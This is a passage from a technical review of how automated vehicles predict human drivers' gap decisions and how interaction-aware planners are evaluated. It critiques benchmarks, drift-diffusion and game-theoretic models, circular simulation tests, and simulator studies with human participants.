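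A high AUC does not guarantee a high true-negative rate when the AV must detect every driver who will accept the gap. Suppose ten drivers accept and ten reject, and a model ranks nine of the accepting drivers above all the rejecting ones but the tenth below them all. The AUC is 0.90, but a threshold low enough to detect the tenth accepting driver also classifies every rejecting driver as accepting. The true-negative rate is then zero, and the AV must brake for all twenty drivers.

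The new measure's score is unstable in small samples because one driver can determine the cutoff. Researchers also set the cutoff after seeing the test results, while a planner on the road has to choose it in advance and would probably do worse.

### Ordinary gaps and surprising ones

Schumann and colleagues used these measures to compare six models. Two neural networks, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, predicted whole paths. The other four predicted only the decision: logistic regression, a random forest (a large set of decision trees), a deep belief network (another kind of neural network), and a model that combined the other five.

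The data came from drone recordings of German motorways and roundabouts and from the 2022 left-turn simulator experiment. The table shows how many gaps were available for predictions at two moments.

| Data | When the gap opened: accepted / rejected | Last useful moment: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane changes | 1,406 / 7,026 | 0 / 7,025 |
| Roundabouts | 662 / 917 | 33 / 913 |
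| Left turns in a simulator | 703 / 724 | 369 / 723 |

No motorway driver accepted a gap after the last useful moment, so the true-negative rate could be calculated only for roundabouts and left turns. A test set containing a fifth of the roundabout data has about seven such acceptances. With so few, random ratings would correctly classify about one in eight of the drivers who rejected the gap.

Accuracy is also misleading on the motorway data, because a model that always predicted rejection would be right 83% of the time. Many of the drivers recorded as rejecting a gap probably had no wish to change lanes. The researchers selected a smaller set of drivers who had apparently considered it, based on signs such as braking behind a slower car or changing lanes after the other vehicle had passed.

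Each model was tested on a random fifth of the data and, separately, on the most unintuitive fifth, which contained the shortest accepted gaps and the longest rejected ones.

On the random test sets, logistic regression had the highest AUC of the four decision-only models in all 16 comparisons. Trajectron++ consistently beat AgentFormer, although AgentFormer has ten times as many adjustable parameters and had predicted pedestrians better. The researchers suspect that AgentFormer overfitted these fairly small datasets. Models generally predicted better from ten past positions than from two, partly because a car that has started to roll reveals its driver's decision.

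Every model did worse on the unintuitive test sets. At the last useful moment, none did substantially better than random ratings at the roundabouts or the left turns.

This test is very harsh. The training data contain the drivers who behaved as expected, so a model learns that people accept long gaps and reject short ones. In the test set, accepted gaps tend to be shorter than rejected ones, so a model that relies on gap size ranks the drivers in roughly the wrong order. To succeed, it must use other signs, such as early movement. Real traffic has a few of these unusual drivers among many ordinary ones, so the result probably exaggerates how often the models would fail. It still shows that the models had learned few signs of an unusual decision beyond the gap itself.

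Schumann and colleagues left the drift-diffusion model out of the benchmark because they could not train it in a reasonable time on data in which almost every encounter is different. The left-turn experiment had only nine kinds of gap, so researchers could compute the model's predictions once for each kind and reuse them. At a real roundabout, each driver faces a different combination of speeds and distances. An AV would need a faster fitting method before it could use the model to learn from ordinary traffic.

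### Does cognitive theory help?

A model with built-in assumptions about how people decide might cope better with situations missing from its training data. In a later study, Schumann and colleagues tested this with the Commotions model, which considers what the other road user wants (see the previous section). They first had to make it about 10,000 times faster.

The study used the same roundabout and left-turn data, plus a simulator dataset in which two roads cross at right angles. The researchers split each dataset into training and test data ten times at random and once with a "critical" split, which again put the shortest accepted and longest rejected gaps in the test set.

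On the random roundabout test sets, the Commotions model had an average displacement error of 1.08 metres, compared with 1.43 metres for Trajectron++ and 1.33 metres for logistic regression. The models were in effect tested on drivers they had not been fitted to, because each recorded driver at a roundabout is usually a different person. This makes the results better evidence of how the models would perform in an AV than results from a random split of the simulator data.

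However, the Commotions model predicts only whether and when a driver will go, not a path through a curved roundabout. To produce these paths, the researchers trained one copy of Trajectron++ on accepted gaps and another on rejected gaps, then used the Commotions predictions to select among their paths. Logistic regression, converted in a similar way, also beat the ordinary Trajectron++, so some of the improvement may come from separating the decision from the path rather than from cognitive theory.

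The next table gives the number of comparisons in which the Commotions model did significantly better or worse than the other models. "Decision" covers the AUC and the true-negative rate.

| Rival | Measure | Comparisons | Random splits: better / worse | Critical split: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Displacement error | 3 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Trajectron++ | Decision | 8 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
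| Logistic regression | Displacement error | 3 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Logistic regression | Decision | 8 | 1 / 2 | 6 / 0 |

The critical split gives the clearest support for cognitive theory, because the Commotions model beat logistic regression there in six of the eight decision comparisons. However, it never beat Trajectron++ on that split and did worse twice, so the theory made the model more robust than a simple statistical baseline but not more robust than a neural network.

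The researchers also chose the model's settings in a way that favoured it. They tried 16 versions and picked the best based on results from the same datasets and types of split. They then used one version for displacement error and another for decisions, so no single version achieved all the results in the table.

The other models also received less information than they can normally use. The Commotions model handles only the current positions and speeds of two vehicles, so the researchers gave every model just two past positions for each vehicle and removed all other traffic. Trajectron++ can use a longer history and the surrounding vehicles, and the earlier benchmark suggests that at least the longer history would have improved its result of 1.43 metres.

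Trajectron++ received positions in two dimensions, while the Commotions model received only each vehicle's distance along its expected path. Logistic regression did better with two-dimensional positions in three of eight comparisons on the roundabout and left-turn data, so the extra information may explain some of the cases where Trajectron++ predicted better than the Commotions model. Schumann and colleagues leave open which of the two models is better overall.

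### Newer networks and the decision itself

Trajectron++ (2020) still serves as a baseline, but newer models have outperformed it. In *PRISA* (2026), which uses roadside laser sensors to assess risk at intersections, the FlowChain model had a substantially lower displacement error than Trajectron++ at every site.

In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) compared four newer networks on gap acceptance at the German roundabouts. The last column gives expected calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies. If a model gives each of a set of gaps a 70% chance of being accepted, and drivers accept 70% of them, the error for those gaps is zero.

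| Model trained on roundabouts | Displacement error, best of six paths | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 1.36 m | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 m | 0.986 | 0.421 |
| ADAPT | 1.74 m | 0.990 | 0.419 |
| FJMP | 2.02 m | 0.990 | 0.259 |

These displacement errors are not comparable with those in the Commotions study, because the score uses only the closest of six predicted paths. A model can therefore score well by including the right path among the six, even if it does not indicate which one is likely.

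Wayformer predicted paths most accurately but decisions least accurately, and FJMP did the reverse. Schumann and colleagues suggest that FJMP benefits from predicting all vehicles together, while Wayformer predicts each one separately. Choosing by displacement error alone would have selected Wayformer, the wrong model for an AV that mainly needs to know who will go first.

The calibration errors are a serious problem for a planner. A model that gave every accepted gap a 51% chance of being accepted and every rejected gap a 49% chance would have a perfect AUC but a calibration error of 0.49. An AV that should slow whenever the chance exceeds 1%, as in the report's opening example, would brake for all of these drivers. The model's ranking would be useful only after engineers converted its outputs into realistic probabilities, which they could do with additional data.

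Training data affected the predicted paths more than the predicted decisions. When the researchers trained the networks only on Argoverse 2, a large dataset mostly from the United States, displacement errors at the German roundabouts were between 3.1 and 5.8 metres, but the AUC for the decisions was still between 0.966 and 0.984. Brief extra training on the roundabout data reduced the displacement errors to between 1.3 and 2.6 metres.

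The usual way of ranking models, by a single published score, is also unreliable. When Schumann and colleagues retrained the networks on nine different divisions of Argoverse 2, FJMP's joint predictions were better than Wayformer's on some divisions and worse on others.

They also altered the recorded movements by up to 25 centimetres in ways designed to mislead the networks. Wayformer's displacement error rose from 1.4 to about 10 metres, while ADAPT's barely changed. But making the alterations four times larger had almost no further effect on Wayformer. Larger alterations would normally be expected to mislead a network more, so this suggests that some other difference in the processed recordings contributed to the failure.

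*STEP* does not include the Commotions model in this comparison, so it remains unclear whether cognitive theory adds anything to the newer networks. FJMP's result does suggest that modelling the vehicles together, which is also central to the Commotions model, helps predict which one will go first.

Recordings from real roads also limit what these tests can show. Mertens, Ruof and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections*, trained a small network to predict gap decisions at a junction in Aachen and a second to predict acceleration. The drone filmed so little of the road that vehicles could reach the junction about 2.5 seconds after entering the picture, although drivers typically require gaps of 4 to 6 seconds, so they extended the recordings backwards by assuming constant speed. After they removed unsuitable scenes,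 only an hour of traffic remained, and they used a tenth of it for validation. Six minutes at one junction can show whether a method works in ordinary traffic there, but will contain few surprising decisions.

### What researchers have tested with accumulation models

The 2026 review by Bontje and colleagues covers 28 publications on evidence accumulation in traffic, including gap acceptance, braking, steering and pedestrian crossing. It supports accumulation most clearly as an explanation of when people respond.

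The main alternative to accumulation is a fixed threshold, in which a driver responds as soon as some quantity becomes large enough. Suppose a car drifts from its lane centre and the error grows steadily. If the error grows four times as fast, a driver with a fixed threshold starts correcting in a quarter of the time, at the same error. A driver who responds when the error added up over time reaches a fixed total starts correcting in half the time, when the error is twice as large. In one steering study in the review, the timing depended on how fast the error grew, as accumulation predicts.

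Seven publications compared accumulation models with fixed-threshold models. The results favoured accumulation in five, showed a partial improvement in one and favoured the threshold in one. Of the five that favoured accumulation, only three fitted both kinds of model to the same data. The other two compared patterns without fitting either model.

The evidence against a fixed reaction time is less direct. In recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, drivers' response times varied with how quickly the danger developed, which a fixed reaction time cannot explain. Accumulation models can explain this variation, but neither of the two publications on these events fitted one to the recordings.

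Accumulation models do not consistently predict better than other types. A multilevel regression predicted brake timing better than an accumulation model in one study, and an accumulation model matched crossing decisions about as well as a neural network did in another. The Commotions test adds little evidence on this point because nobody removed the accumulation step from the model to see whether its predictions got worse.

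Of five publications that compared collapsing boundaries with fixed ones, two favoured collapsing boundaries, two favoured fixed ones, and the result of the fifth depended on how the researchers scored the models. Two publications that estimated a separate boundary for each condition found that people needed the least evidence at intermediate times to arrival. The usual collapsing boundary cannot produce this U-shape because it only shrinks as the vehicle approaches. The Delft experiments may therefore disagree because both formulas are too simple.

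Half of the publications pooled all participants into one set of parameters. Only one of these also fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates each person's parameters while assuming that they come from a common distribution. Both fits showed the same patterns, which is reassuring for that task but provides little evidence about the other 13 publications.

Ten of the 28 publications tested a model on data not used to fit it:

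| Type of test | Publications |
|---|---|
| Predicting individual observations kept aside | 4 |
| Predicting an experimental condition kept aside | 4 |
| Applying the model to an independent dataset | 3 |

One publication appears in two rows of the table. The drift-diffusion models for left turns have passed only the second kind of test, and those for overtaking have passed none. No publication in the review tested an overtaking model on new data.

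The evidence from the 28 publications is also not fully independent. Bontje and colleagues disclose that eight datasets appear in more than one publication, ten publications use closely related versions of the gap-based drift-diffusion model, and 23 have at least one author who also worked on the review. A test by an unconnected group on drivers from a different country would add more than another refinement of the model.

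### An emergency model that fits but may not predict

How well a driver model appears to predict decisions depends heavily on the test and the measure, as a drift-diffusion study of emergencies illustrates. In *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) put 58 drivers in a moving-base simulator. Each driver faced a car cutting in, a car ahead braking hard, and a stationary obstacle that appeared when the car ahead changed lanes. The model predicts whether the driver will brake or steer, and when.

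The researchers fitted the model separately to each emergency and compared its predictions with the same data. They describe no test on held-out data. The model has 11 parameters, but in the cut-in scenario 54 drivers braked and only four steered, which is far too few to show when drivers prefer to steer.

Huang and colleagues also compared the model with conventional driver models in this scenario. The table shows two car-following models that can brake but not steer, whose results they report together.

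| Initial speed | Accuracy: drift-diffusion | Accuracy: brake-only | Collisions: drift-diffusion | Collisions: brake-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 km/h | 95.4% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 106 km/h | 95.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 114 km/h | 84.7% | 87.5% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 122 km/h | 87.5% | 90.5% | 0% | 2.1% |

The paper concludes that the drift-diffusion model predicts drivers' decisions more accurately, but the brake-only models were more accurate at every speed. Their accuracy was easy to achieve, because they always predict braking and nearly every driver braked.

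Accuracy may also understate how well the drift-diffusion model predicts decisions. Suppose 90% of drivers brake and a model correctly gives each driver a 90% chance of braking. If researchers use that probability to simulate choices at random and compare them with the real ones, the two agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A model that always predicts braking scores 90%, although it gives an AV no indication that a driver might steer. A score based on the predicted probabilities would avoid this problem.

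Two of the 58 drivers had an accident in the cut-in scenario, so a model that never crashes is safer than the people it is supposed to describe. The absence of collisions is therefore not evidence of a good human model, and an AV that relied on such a model to predict people could be too confident.

The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to these drivers but took standard parameter values for some of the other models from earlier studies. The study shows that a drift-diffusion model can describe some choices between braking and steering, but the model's predictions for new drivers remain untested.

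### Checking the manoeuvre before the details

The remaining problem is deciding whether a driver model is good enough for a particular planner. Interaction-aware planners use a driver model to predict how people will respond to the AV. Researchers usually demonstrate these planners in simple simulations, where the other drivers are often simulated too. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) argue that researchers should first test the driver model by itself, on recordings of real traffic.

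Their procedure has three steps:

1. Select every example of the relevant manoeuvre from natural driving data, preferably recorded without the drivers' knowledge. Choosing examples by hand could remove the variation that the model needs to handle.
2. Check the tactical behaviour, meaning which manoeuvre the model performs. A predicted crash counts as a failure if the real driver changed lanes safely.
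3. For the remaining cases, check the operational behaviour, meaning how the model performs the manoeuvre, including its timing and safety margins.

Checking the manoeuvre first catches large mistakes that a small displacement error would hide. For example, a predicted path may be only slightly to one side of the real one and still hit a car in the next lane.

Siebinga and colleagues tried the procedure on a driver model they rebuilt from Sadigh and colleagues' planner, which was introduced at the start of the report. In this model, drivers maximise a reward for keeping their preferred speed, staying in lane and on the road, and avoiding other vehicles. An algorithm uses each driver's recorded movements to estimate how much that driver values each of these goals.

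The researchers extracted 5,581 lane changes to the left on German motorways. The algorithm failed to find usable values for 2,302 of them. For each of the remaining 3,279, they put a simulated driver with the estimated values in the situation the real driver had faced and gave it perfect knowledge of where the surrounding vehicles would go.

| Result | Share of simulated drivers |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the real driver did | 40.2% |
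| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

If the failed estimates count as failures, the method reproduced the lane change in only 24% of the original cases, even though this was not a held-out test. Each simulated driver faced the same situation that was used to estimate its values.

The simulated drivers who changed lanes tended to do so later, with less time before they would have hit the car in front. Those who stayed in lane followed too closely and did not show the small variations in distance typical of human drivers.

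The result applies to this version of the model, which differs from the original. The simulated drivers planned only a fifth of a second ahead. At the average speed of about 107 km/h, a car travels 6 metres in that time, so the short horizon may have caused some of the crashes. The researchers also used each driver's highest recorded speed as the preferred speed, which may explain some of the failed estimates.

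Siebinga and colleagues set no general limit on prediction error because the acceptable error depends on the planner. A planner that keeps a large margin and updates its prediction many times a second may still drive safely with a poor driver model, but one that relies on another driver making room may not. They suggest finding the largest prediction error at which a planner still drives safely, then checking whether the driver model stays within it. Their case study shows how far the model was from human behaviour, but it did not include a planner, so it does not show how dangerous those errors would have been.

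## Planners that contain a model of the human driver, tested in simulation

A planner with a driver model can predict that another driver will make room for the automated vehicle, which keeps the vehicle from freezing. The vehicle's safety then depends on people behaving as the model predicts, but designers usually test such planners in simulations without human drivers.

### A plan for each decision the human might make

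Oliveira, Nair and Wahlberg (2023), in *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control*, describe a planner for merges and intersections where neither vehicle has priority. It works as follows:

1. The planner assumes that the human driver will make one decision, at a fixed point on the approach. Until then it expects the HDV to hold its speed.
2. At that point the prediction splits into branches, one for each possible decision. At an intersection the driver can cross or stop. At a merge the driver can speed up, hold speed or slow down.
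3. For each branch, the planner calculates where the HDV would be at every later moment. In the merging branches, the modelled driver also keeps a distance from the AV if it is ahead.
4. The planner prepares a path for the AV in each branch. These paths stay identical until shortly after the human's decision, because the AV needs time to see what the human has decided.
5. Each branch has a probability, and the planner chooses the set of paths with the lowest expected cost.
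6. The AV carries out the first step and the planner repeats the calculation. Once the AV can tell what the human decided, that branch gets a probability of 1 and the others drop out.

The expected cost is the sum of P × J over all branches, where P is a branch's probability and J is its cost. Step 4 accounts for the AV's reaction delay. At 15 m/s, an AV that needs a second to recognise the human's decision travels 15 metres before it can respond, so a planner that ignored this delay would leave margins that are too small.

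In a merging example, the AV plans to go behind the HDV if the driver speeds up or holds speed, and ahead if the driver slows. A more cautious planner must find a single path that is safe in all three cases, so it always goes behind.

The driver model also affects whether an AV waiting at the side of a road pulls out ahead of a faster approaching car. The AV waits if its planner assumes that the car will hold its speed, but pulls out if the planner assumes that the driver will adapt. Oliveira and colleagues limit how hard the modelled driver can brake, so that the AV's plan does not depend on others making an emergency stop.

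Their only comparison over repeated runs involves a traffic light that the AV cannot see clearly. The branching planner, which assumed a 50% chance of red, had a lower average cost than one that always assumed red, and was equally safe. A third planner, which expected green and kept an emergency plan in reserve, did about as well when red lights were rare but braked abruptly when they were common. These results are decent evidence for the branching planner, but they don't test the driver model, because a traffic light does not react to the AV.

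### Speeding up so that the human stops

For the intersection, the planner uses a decision rule from a simulator study by Marti, Morice and Montagne, in which 30 experienced drivers approached an intersection:

P(cross) = w / (1 + exp(−a × CTcross)) + (1 − w) / (1 + exp(−b × CTstop))

CTcross and CTstop are the "critical times" to cross and to stop, which measure how safe each option still is. The constants a and b determine how strongly each time affects the choice, and w divides the weight between the two times. Researchers estimate a, b and w by fitting the rule to drivers' choices.

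Suppose w is 0.6, a is 2 and b is −1. These values are invented, but b has to be negative if drivers are less likely to cross when stopping is easy. With both critical times at 1 second, the chance that the driver crosses is 64%. If the AV speeds up and CTcross falls to −1 second, the chance drops to 18%. The AV's motion therefore changes the probabilities in the tree.

The rule combines two logistic curves and is not a drift-diffusion model. It gives the probability of crossing at one moment and does not predict response time.

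Oliveira and colleagues ran the intersection example with and without the decision rule. Without it, the predicted chance that the human stops is fixed at 50%, and the AV slows down to cope with either decision. With the rule, the AV speeds up about 5 seconds into the plan to signal that it intends to cross, and the predicted chance that the human stops rises to 85.6%. In the remaining 14.4% of cases, the AV has to make a more abrupt manoeuvre.

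No human drivers took part in this test. The rule produced the figure of 0.856 for a plan that the planner chose partly to raise that figure, so it does not measure how often drivers stop. Real drivers may respond less than the rule predicts. In the left-turn experiment described earlier, a one-second acceleration by the AV had no clear effect on drivers' choices, although a longer one did.

The two versions behave so differently because, with fixed odds, the planner can reduce its expected cost only by making the bad outcome less costly. When the odds depend on the AV's motion, the planner can also make the bad outcome look less likely. This rewards pushy driving whenever the model overestimates how readily people give way.

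### What a wrong probability costs

A simpler example with invented costs shows how much depends on the predicted probability. Going costs the AV 1 if the human yields and 50 if not. Waiting always costs 5. If p is the chance that the human does not yield, the expected cost of going is

1 × (1 − p) + 50 × p = 1 + 49 × p

This is less than 5 only if p is below 4/49, or about 8%.

Suppose the driver model predicts a 5% chance that the human driver won't yield. Going then has an expected cost of 3.45, which is 1.55 less than waiting, so the AV goes. If the true chance is 15%, the expected cost of going is 8.35, or 3.35 more than waiting. Over 100 such encounters, an average of 15 drivers fail to yield instead of the predicted five, and the total cost averages 835 instead of the 500 for waiting.

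Overestimating the probability adds less cost than underestimating it. If the model predicts 15% and the true probability is 5%, the AV waits at a cost of 5, when going would have had a cost of 3.45.

The neural networks in the previous section had calibration errors much larger than ten percentage points, so a planner's estimate could easily fall above 8% when the true value is below it, or the reverse.

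A tree can make the planner more tolerant of errors in the driver model if the AV keeps an escape route open. If the AV can still brake safely when the human fails to yield, that outcome might carry a penalty of 15 instead of 50. Going is then better as long as p, the probability that the human fails to yield, is below 29%, and the same wrong forecast does no harm.

Planners that try to influence people also risk overestimating how much people will respond. Suppose holding speed leaves p at 15%, while speeding up is predicted to reduce it to 5% but raises the cost of a failure from 50 to 60. Speeding up then has the lowest expected cost, at 3.95. But if drivers ignore the acceleration, p stays at 15% and the actual expected cost is 9.85, which is worse than either holding speed or waiting. Testing the model on ordinary traffic data could easily miss this error, because the model correctly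 predicts how often drivers normally yield and is wrong only about the effect of speeding up.

### From influence to games

Planning that uses the AV's influence on other drivers goes back to Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 planner, which approximates the human as a driver who acts to maximize a reward function. For each set of actions the AV might take, the planner computes the response that would give the human the highest reward. It then selects the actions that lead to the best outcome for the AV, given that response.

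Suppose the AV moves in front of a human-driven car and, as an invented example, the human's reward is −2 for braking and −100 for holding speed and colliding. The modelled human brakes, so the AV can merge. In the researchers' poster on this work, their planner predicts that the human will brake and merges ahead, while a planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind.

In some cases, the AV blocks two lanes to make a driver move to a third, or backs up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. The optimisation produced these behaviours without anyone programming them, which makes them hard to foresee. A real driver may also not understand why a car is reversing at an intersection.

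*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this work, describes using imitation learning to build models of human driving. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) report that eight participants drove against the controller in a simulator with a view from above. The analysis relied mainly on inspecting averaged paths and on whether the human yielded.

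A related version by the same group allows for differences between drivers. It rewards the AV for reducing its uncertainty about the human as well as for making progress. If the AV estimates that a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If it edges into the lane and the driver's reaction raises the probability of "attentive" to 90%, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits and the AV is rewarded for the 0.53-bit reduction. As a result, the AV does things such as inching forward at intersections to see whether another driver will let it through.

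Such planners can produce selfish driving. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) proposes adding a term to the AV's cost function for the inconvenience to the other driver, defined as the increase in that driver's cost caused by the AV's actions. If merging lowers the AV's own cost by 3 and raises the other driver's by 4, the AV merges when the other driver's loss has half the weight of its own gain, and waits when the two have equal weight. Cosgun, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2018) control this balance with a "selfishness factor". They tested six values with 21 people on a simulated motorway where the AV and the human merged into each other's lanes.

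More recent planners are often formulated as games. In a Stackelberg game, the leader moves first, knowing how the follower will respond. Sadigh and colleagues' planner already had this form, with the AV as leader. *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to overtaking on a one-way road with two lanes. The follower is the driver whom the AV overtakes. In the model, this driver wants to hold speed, avoid harsh acceleration or braking and, once the AV is slightly ahead, open a gap of 2 seconds.

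The researchers adjusted the importance of these goals by trial and error until the model matched the most common responses in recordings from German motorways. They also measured how much real drivers' responses varied, and found the most variation when the overtaking car was about half a second ahead and might be about to move back in. The planner uses this variation to limit the probability of coming too close. This is an advance on assuming that everyone responds in the same way, but the data come from motorway drivers, who have no reason to fear a head-on collision.

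Merging planners have moved in a similar direction. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, drop the assumption that drivers reason perfectly. In their game, the probability p that the AV yields changes according to

dp/dt = p × (1 − p) × (payoff from yielding − payoff from merging)

The AV's probability of yielding, p, rises towards 1 as long as yielding has the higher payoff, and otherwise falls towards 0. The other driver's probability of yielding follows the same kind of equation, and the AV acts on the stable outcome.

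The payoffs depend on the driver's "driving style", a number between 0 and 1 for how much the driver values speed over comfort. The AV starts with an estimate of 0.5 and speeds up to test the driver's reaction. If it expects the driver to yield and the driver accelerates instead, it rules out the lower values. If it has ruled out everything below 0.6, for example, its new estimate is 0.8, the middle of the remaining range. In one simulation, the AV accelerated, the driver behind the gap accelerated too, and the AV merged in front of a more accommodating driver further back. The researchers chose the payoffs by hand and did not fit them to data from human drivers.

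Costa and colleagues' 2026 planner is the only one compared below that overtakes against oncoming traffic. It avoids everywhere the other vehicles could physically reach, without modeling human decisions. It plans 35 seconds ahead and replans every 5 seconds. In the one simulated scenario, it stayed behind a slow car for about 30 seconds, until there was room to pass even in the worst case, and was back in its lane by 55 seconds.

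| Planner | Was the human model fitted to people? | Does it overtake against oncoming traffic? | Who played the human in tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues | Yes, learned from human driving | No | Eight people in a simulator |
| Oliveira and colleagues | The decision rule was; the speed and following rules were not | No | Software |
| Yu and colleagues | Tuned to motorway recordings | No | Software |
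| Liu, Guo and colleagues | No | No | Software |
| Costa and colleagues | No model of human decisions | Yes | Software |

None of these planners yet uses a fitted drift-diffusion model like those from the experiments on left turns and overtaking. Adding one to Oliveira and colleagues' tree would require more branches. The tree now has two, because the human decides once, at a fixed point on the road, whether to go or stay. In a drift-diffusion model the driver can decide at any moment, so the tree would need separate branches for a driver who goes after a quarter of a second, half a second and so on. Covering 2 seconds in this way would take eight "go" branches and one for staying.

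The planner could then estimate how likely a driver who has not yet moved is to go in the next second. The extra branches would take more computing time, which *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* notes is a general problem with richer models of people. The larger obstacle is probably the parameters, which differed so much between the two overtaking experiments that the values from one predicted the other poorly.

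### When the simulated driver shares the planner's assumptions

In the earlier example, the planner's driver model predicts that 5% of people fail to yield. If the simulator uses the same model to drive the other car, about 5% of the simulated drivers fail to yield, the average cost of going is 3.45, and the planner outperforms one that always waits. This test is circular because the simulator shares the planner's main assumption, so the result would be the same even if 15% or 50% of real drivers failed to yield.

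In Yu and colleagues' overtaking tests, the simulated driver solves nearly the same optimisation problem as the planner's driver model, with different weights to make it "polite" or "aggressive". This tests how the planner handles drivers who differ from the typical driver in its model. But both simulated drivers still have only the objectives included in that model.

The aggressive driver is also less of a threat than its name suggests, because its top speed is 17.9 m/s and the AV's is 19.7 m/s. The researchers chose these limits so that overtaking would always be possible, but a real driver who wanted to block the AV could go faster. Even with its higher top speed, the AV was at one point only 1.19 seconds ahead of the aggressive driver after moving back into the lane, compared with 2.42 seconds for the polite one.

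A planner without a model of human decisions can have the same problem. The planner by Costa and colleagues guarantees safety only if no vehicle accelerates or brakes at more than 0.9 m/s², which is gentle. In their simulation, the first oncoming car accelerates at exactly that limit. A driver who accelerated at 2 m/s² for 3 seconds would be about 5 metres beyond the planner's worst case.

Liu, Guo and colleagues avoid the most direct form of circularity because their simulated drivers don't use the planner's game. They use the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following model that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead. Their planner had no collisions in 100 tests, while three rival planners had none, one and six. But all the tests started from the same positions and varied the following distance of only one driver. Even if the true collision rate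 were 3%, 100 tests would have no collisions about 5% of the time. Liu, Guo and colleagues also present their results as evidence of social acceptance, but they measured it by quantities such as smoothness and time to collision and didn't ask any drivers what they would accept.

Simulation is still useful for finding programming errors and checking whether a planner is fast enough. Costa and colleagues' planner, for instance, took at most 0.23 seconds to produce a plan. Comparing two versions of a planner in the same simulation can also show what a particular component does, as in the intersection example. However, a circular test cannot provide an estimate of how safe the planner would be among people.

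Siebinga and colleagues proposed the easiest remedy, which is to check the driver model against recorded traffic before putting it in a planner. Designers could also give the simulated drivers a different model from the planner's and make them steadily less cooperative until the planner fails. In the cost example, raising the share of drivers who do not yield from 5% to 20% would show that going stops being worthwhile at about 8%. The designers would then know how accurate their driver model has to be, even without knowing the true share.

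Replaying recorded human driving does not solve the problem, because recorded drivers cannot react to the AV. Scarì and colleagues also warn that the simple models commonly used for reactive simulated drivers are known to misrepresent people. Neither approach can show how an encounter feels to the other driver, which requires a person to drive the other car.

### Putting people in the other car

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Like Implicit Intention Expression for Autonomous Driving Motion Planning*, based their planner on drone recordings of human drivers and tested it with different people. The recordings show 268 encounters in Tianjin between a car turning left and a car going straight on. Turning drivers who went first tended to steer early, before the stop line, while those who yielded continued straight and turned later. The planner restricts the AV to paths that match its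 own decision, so that an oncoming driver can tell what the AV has decided. It uses the human data to shape how the AV drives, not to predict what the oncoming driver will do.

Fourteen people then drove the oncoming car in a simulator for a total of 280 encounters, half with this planner and half with a similar one that did not restrict its paths. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how clearly the AV expressed its intention was 5 for this planner and 3 for the other. Drivers also said they understood the AV earlier with this planner.

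The evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest, because each person gave ten ratings for each planner and the analysis seems to treat them all as independent. The difference in clarity was also uncertain when neither car had a clear advantage (p = 0.057), which is when a signal would be most useful. Drivers can also find an AV easy to understand without making safer decisions.

Scarì and colleagues argue that researchers should measure more than one side of an encounter. Their framework has four areas, and they recommend choosing at least one measure from each:

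- Interaction effect is how the encounter makes the driver feel, such as whether the driver feels safe.
- Interaction perception is whether the driver finds the AV understandable, predictable and socially appropriate.
- Interaction effort is the mental and physical work that the AV causes the driver.
- Interaction ability is how well the AV performs, for example in avoiding collisions and completing merges.

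Most planner papers report only measures from the last area. To show what this leaves out, Scarì and colleagues tested Sadigh and colleagues' controller after readjusting its settings for a new simulator. Twenty people, in ten pairs, wore virtual-reality headsets and drove on a motorway with a merging lane. Each took part in 40 merges, half with the other participant and half with the AV, sometimes as the merging driver and sometimes as the driver already on the motorway. The researchers told each pair that they would meet only each other on the road.

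Collision rates were about 3% with the AV and 1% with another person. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were too few collisions (14 in all) to show that the AV was as safe as a person.

The other measures were less favourable. Participants spent more time looking at the AV than at a human-driven car, which the researchers interpret as a sign of higher workload. At the end of a merge, they reported feeling safe less often and unsafe more often when the other car was the AV. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and several described the AVs as unpredictable or aggressive. The questionnaire asked about colour, which may have prompted some of these answers.

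Those who noticed a difference changed how they drove. Five said they took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead of the AV, and seven became more cautious. An AV's driving style can therefore alter the behaviour that its driver model is supposed to predict. A model fitted to encounters between two human drivers would not capture this effect, and neither would any simulation built on it.

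The participants were young, mostly students and researchers at TU Delft, and had no rear-view mirrors, which probably affected how often they turned to look at the other car. The study also cannot show that the driver model caused the AV's unpleasant behaviour. The model may be the cause, since a rebuilt version of it reproduced real lane changes poorly in the previous section, but the readjusted settings could also be responsible. Testing the same planner with two different driver models and the same participants would distinguish between these explanations.

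## Safety evidence from driving tests and vehicles on public roads

The planners in the previous section were mostly evaluated with simulated drivers, in tests their own designers chose. Independent assessments and crash records give better evidence of how well AVs respond when a driver does something unexpected.

### Too cautious and unsafe at once

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues assessed Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a University of Michigan test track. They gave the software the true positions of other road users, so sensor errors cannot explain its failures.

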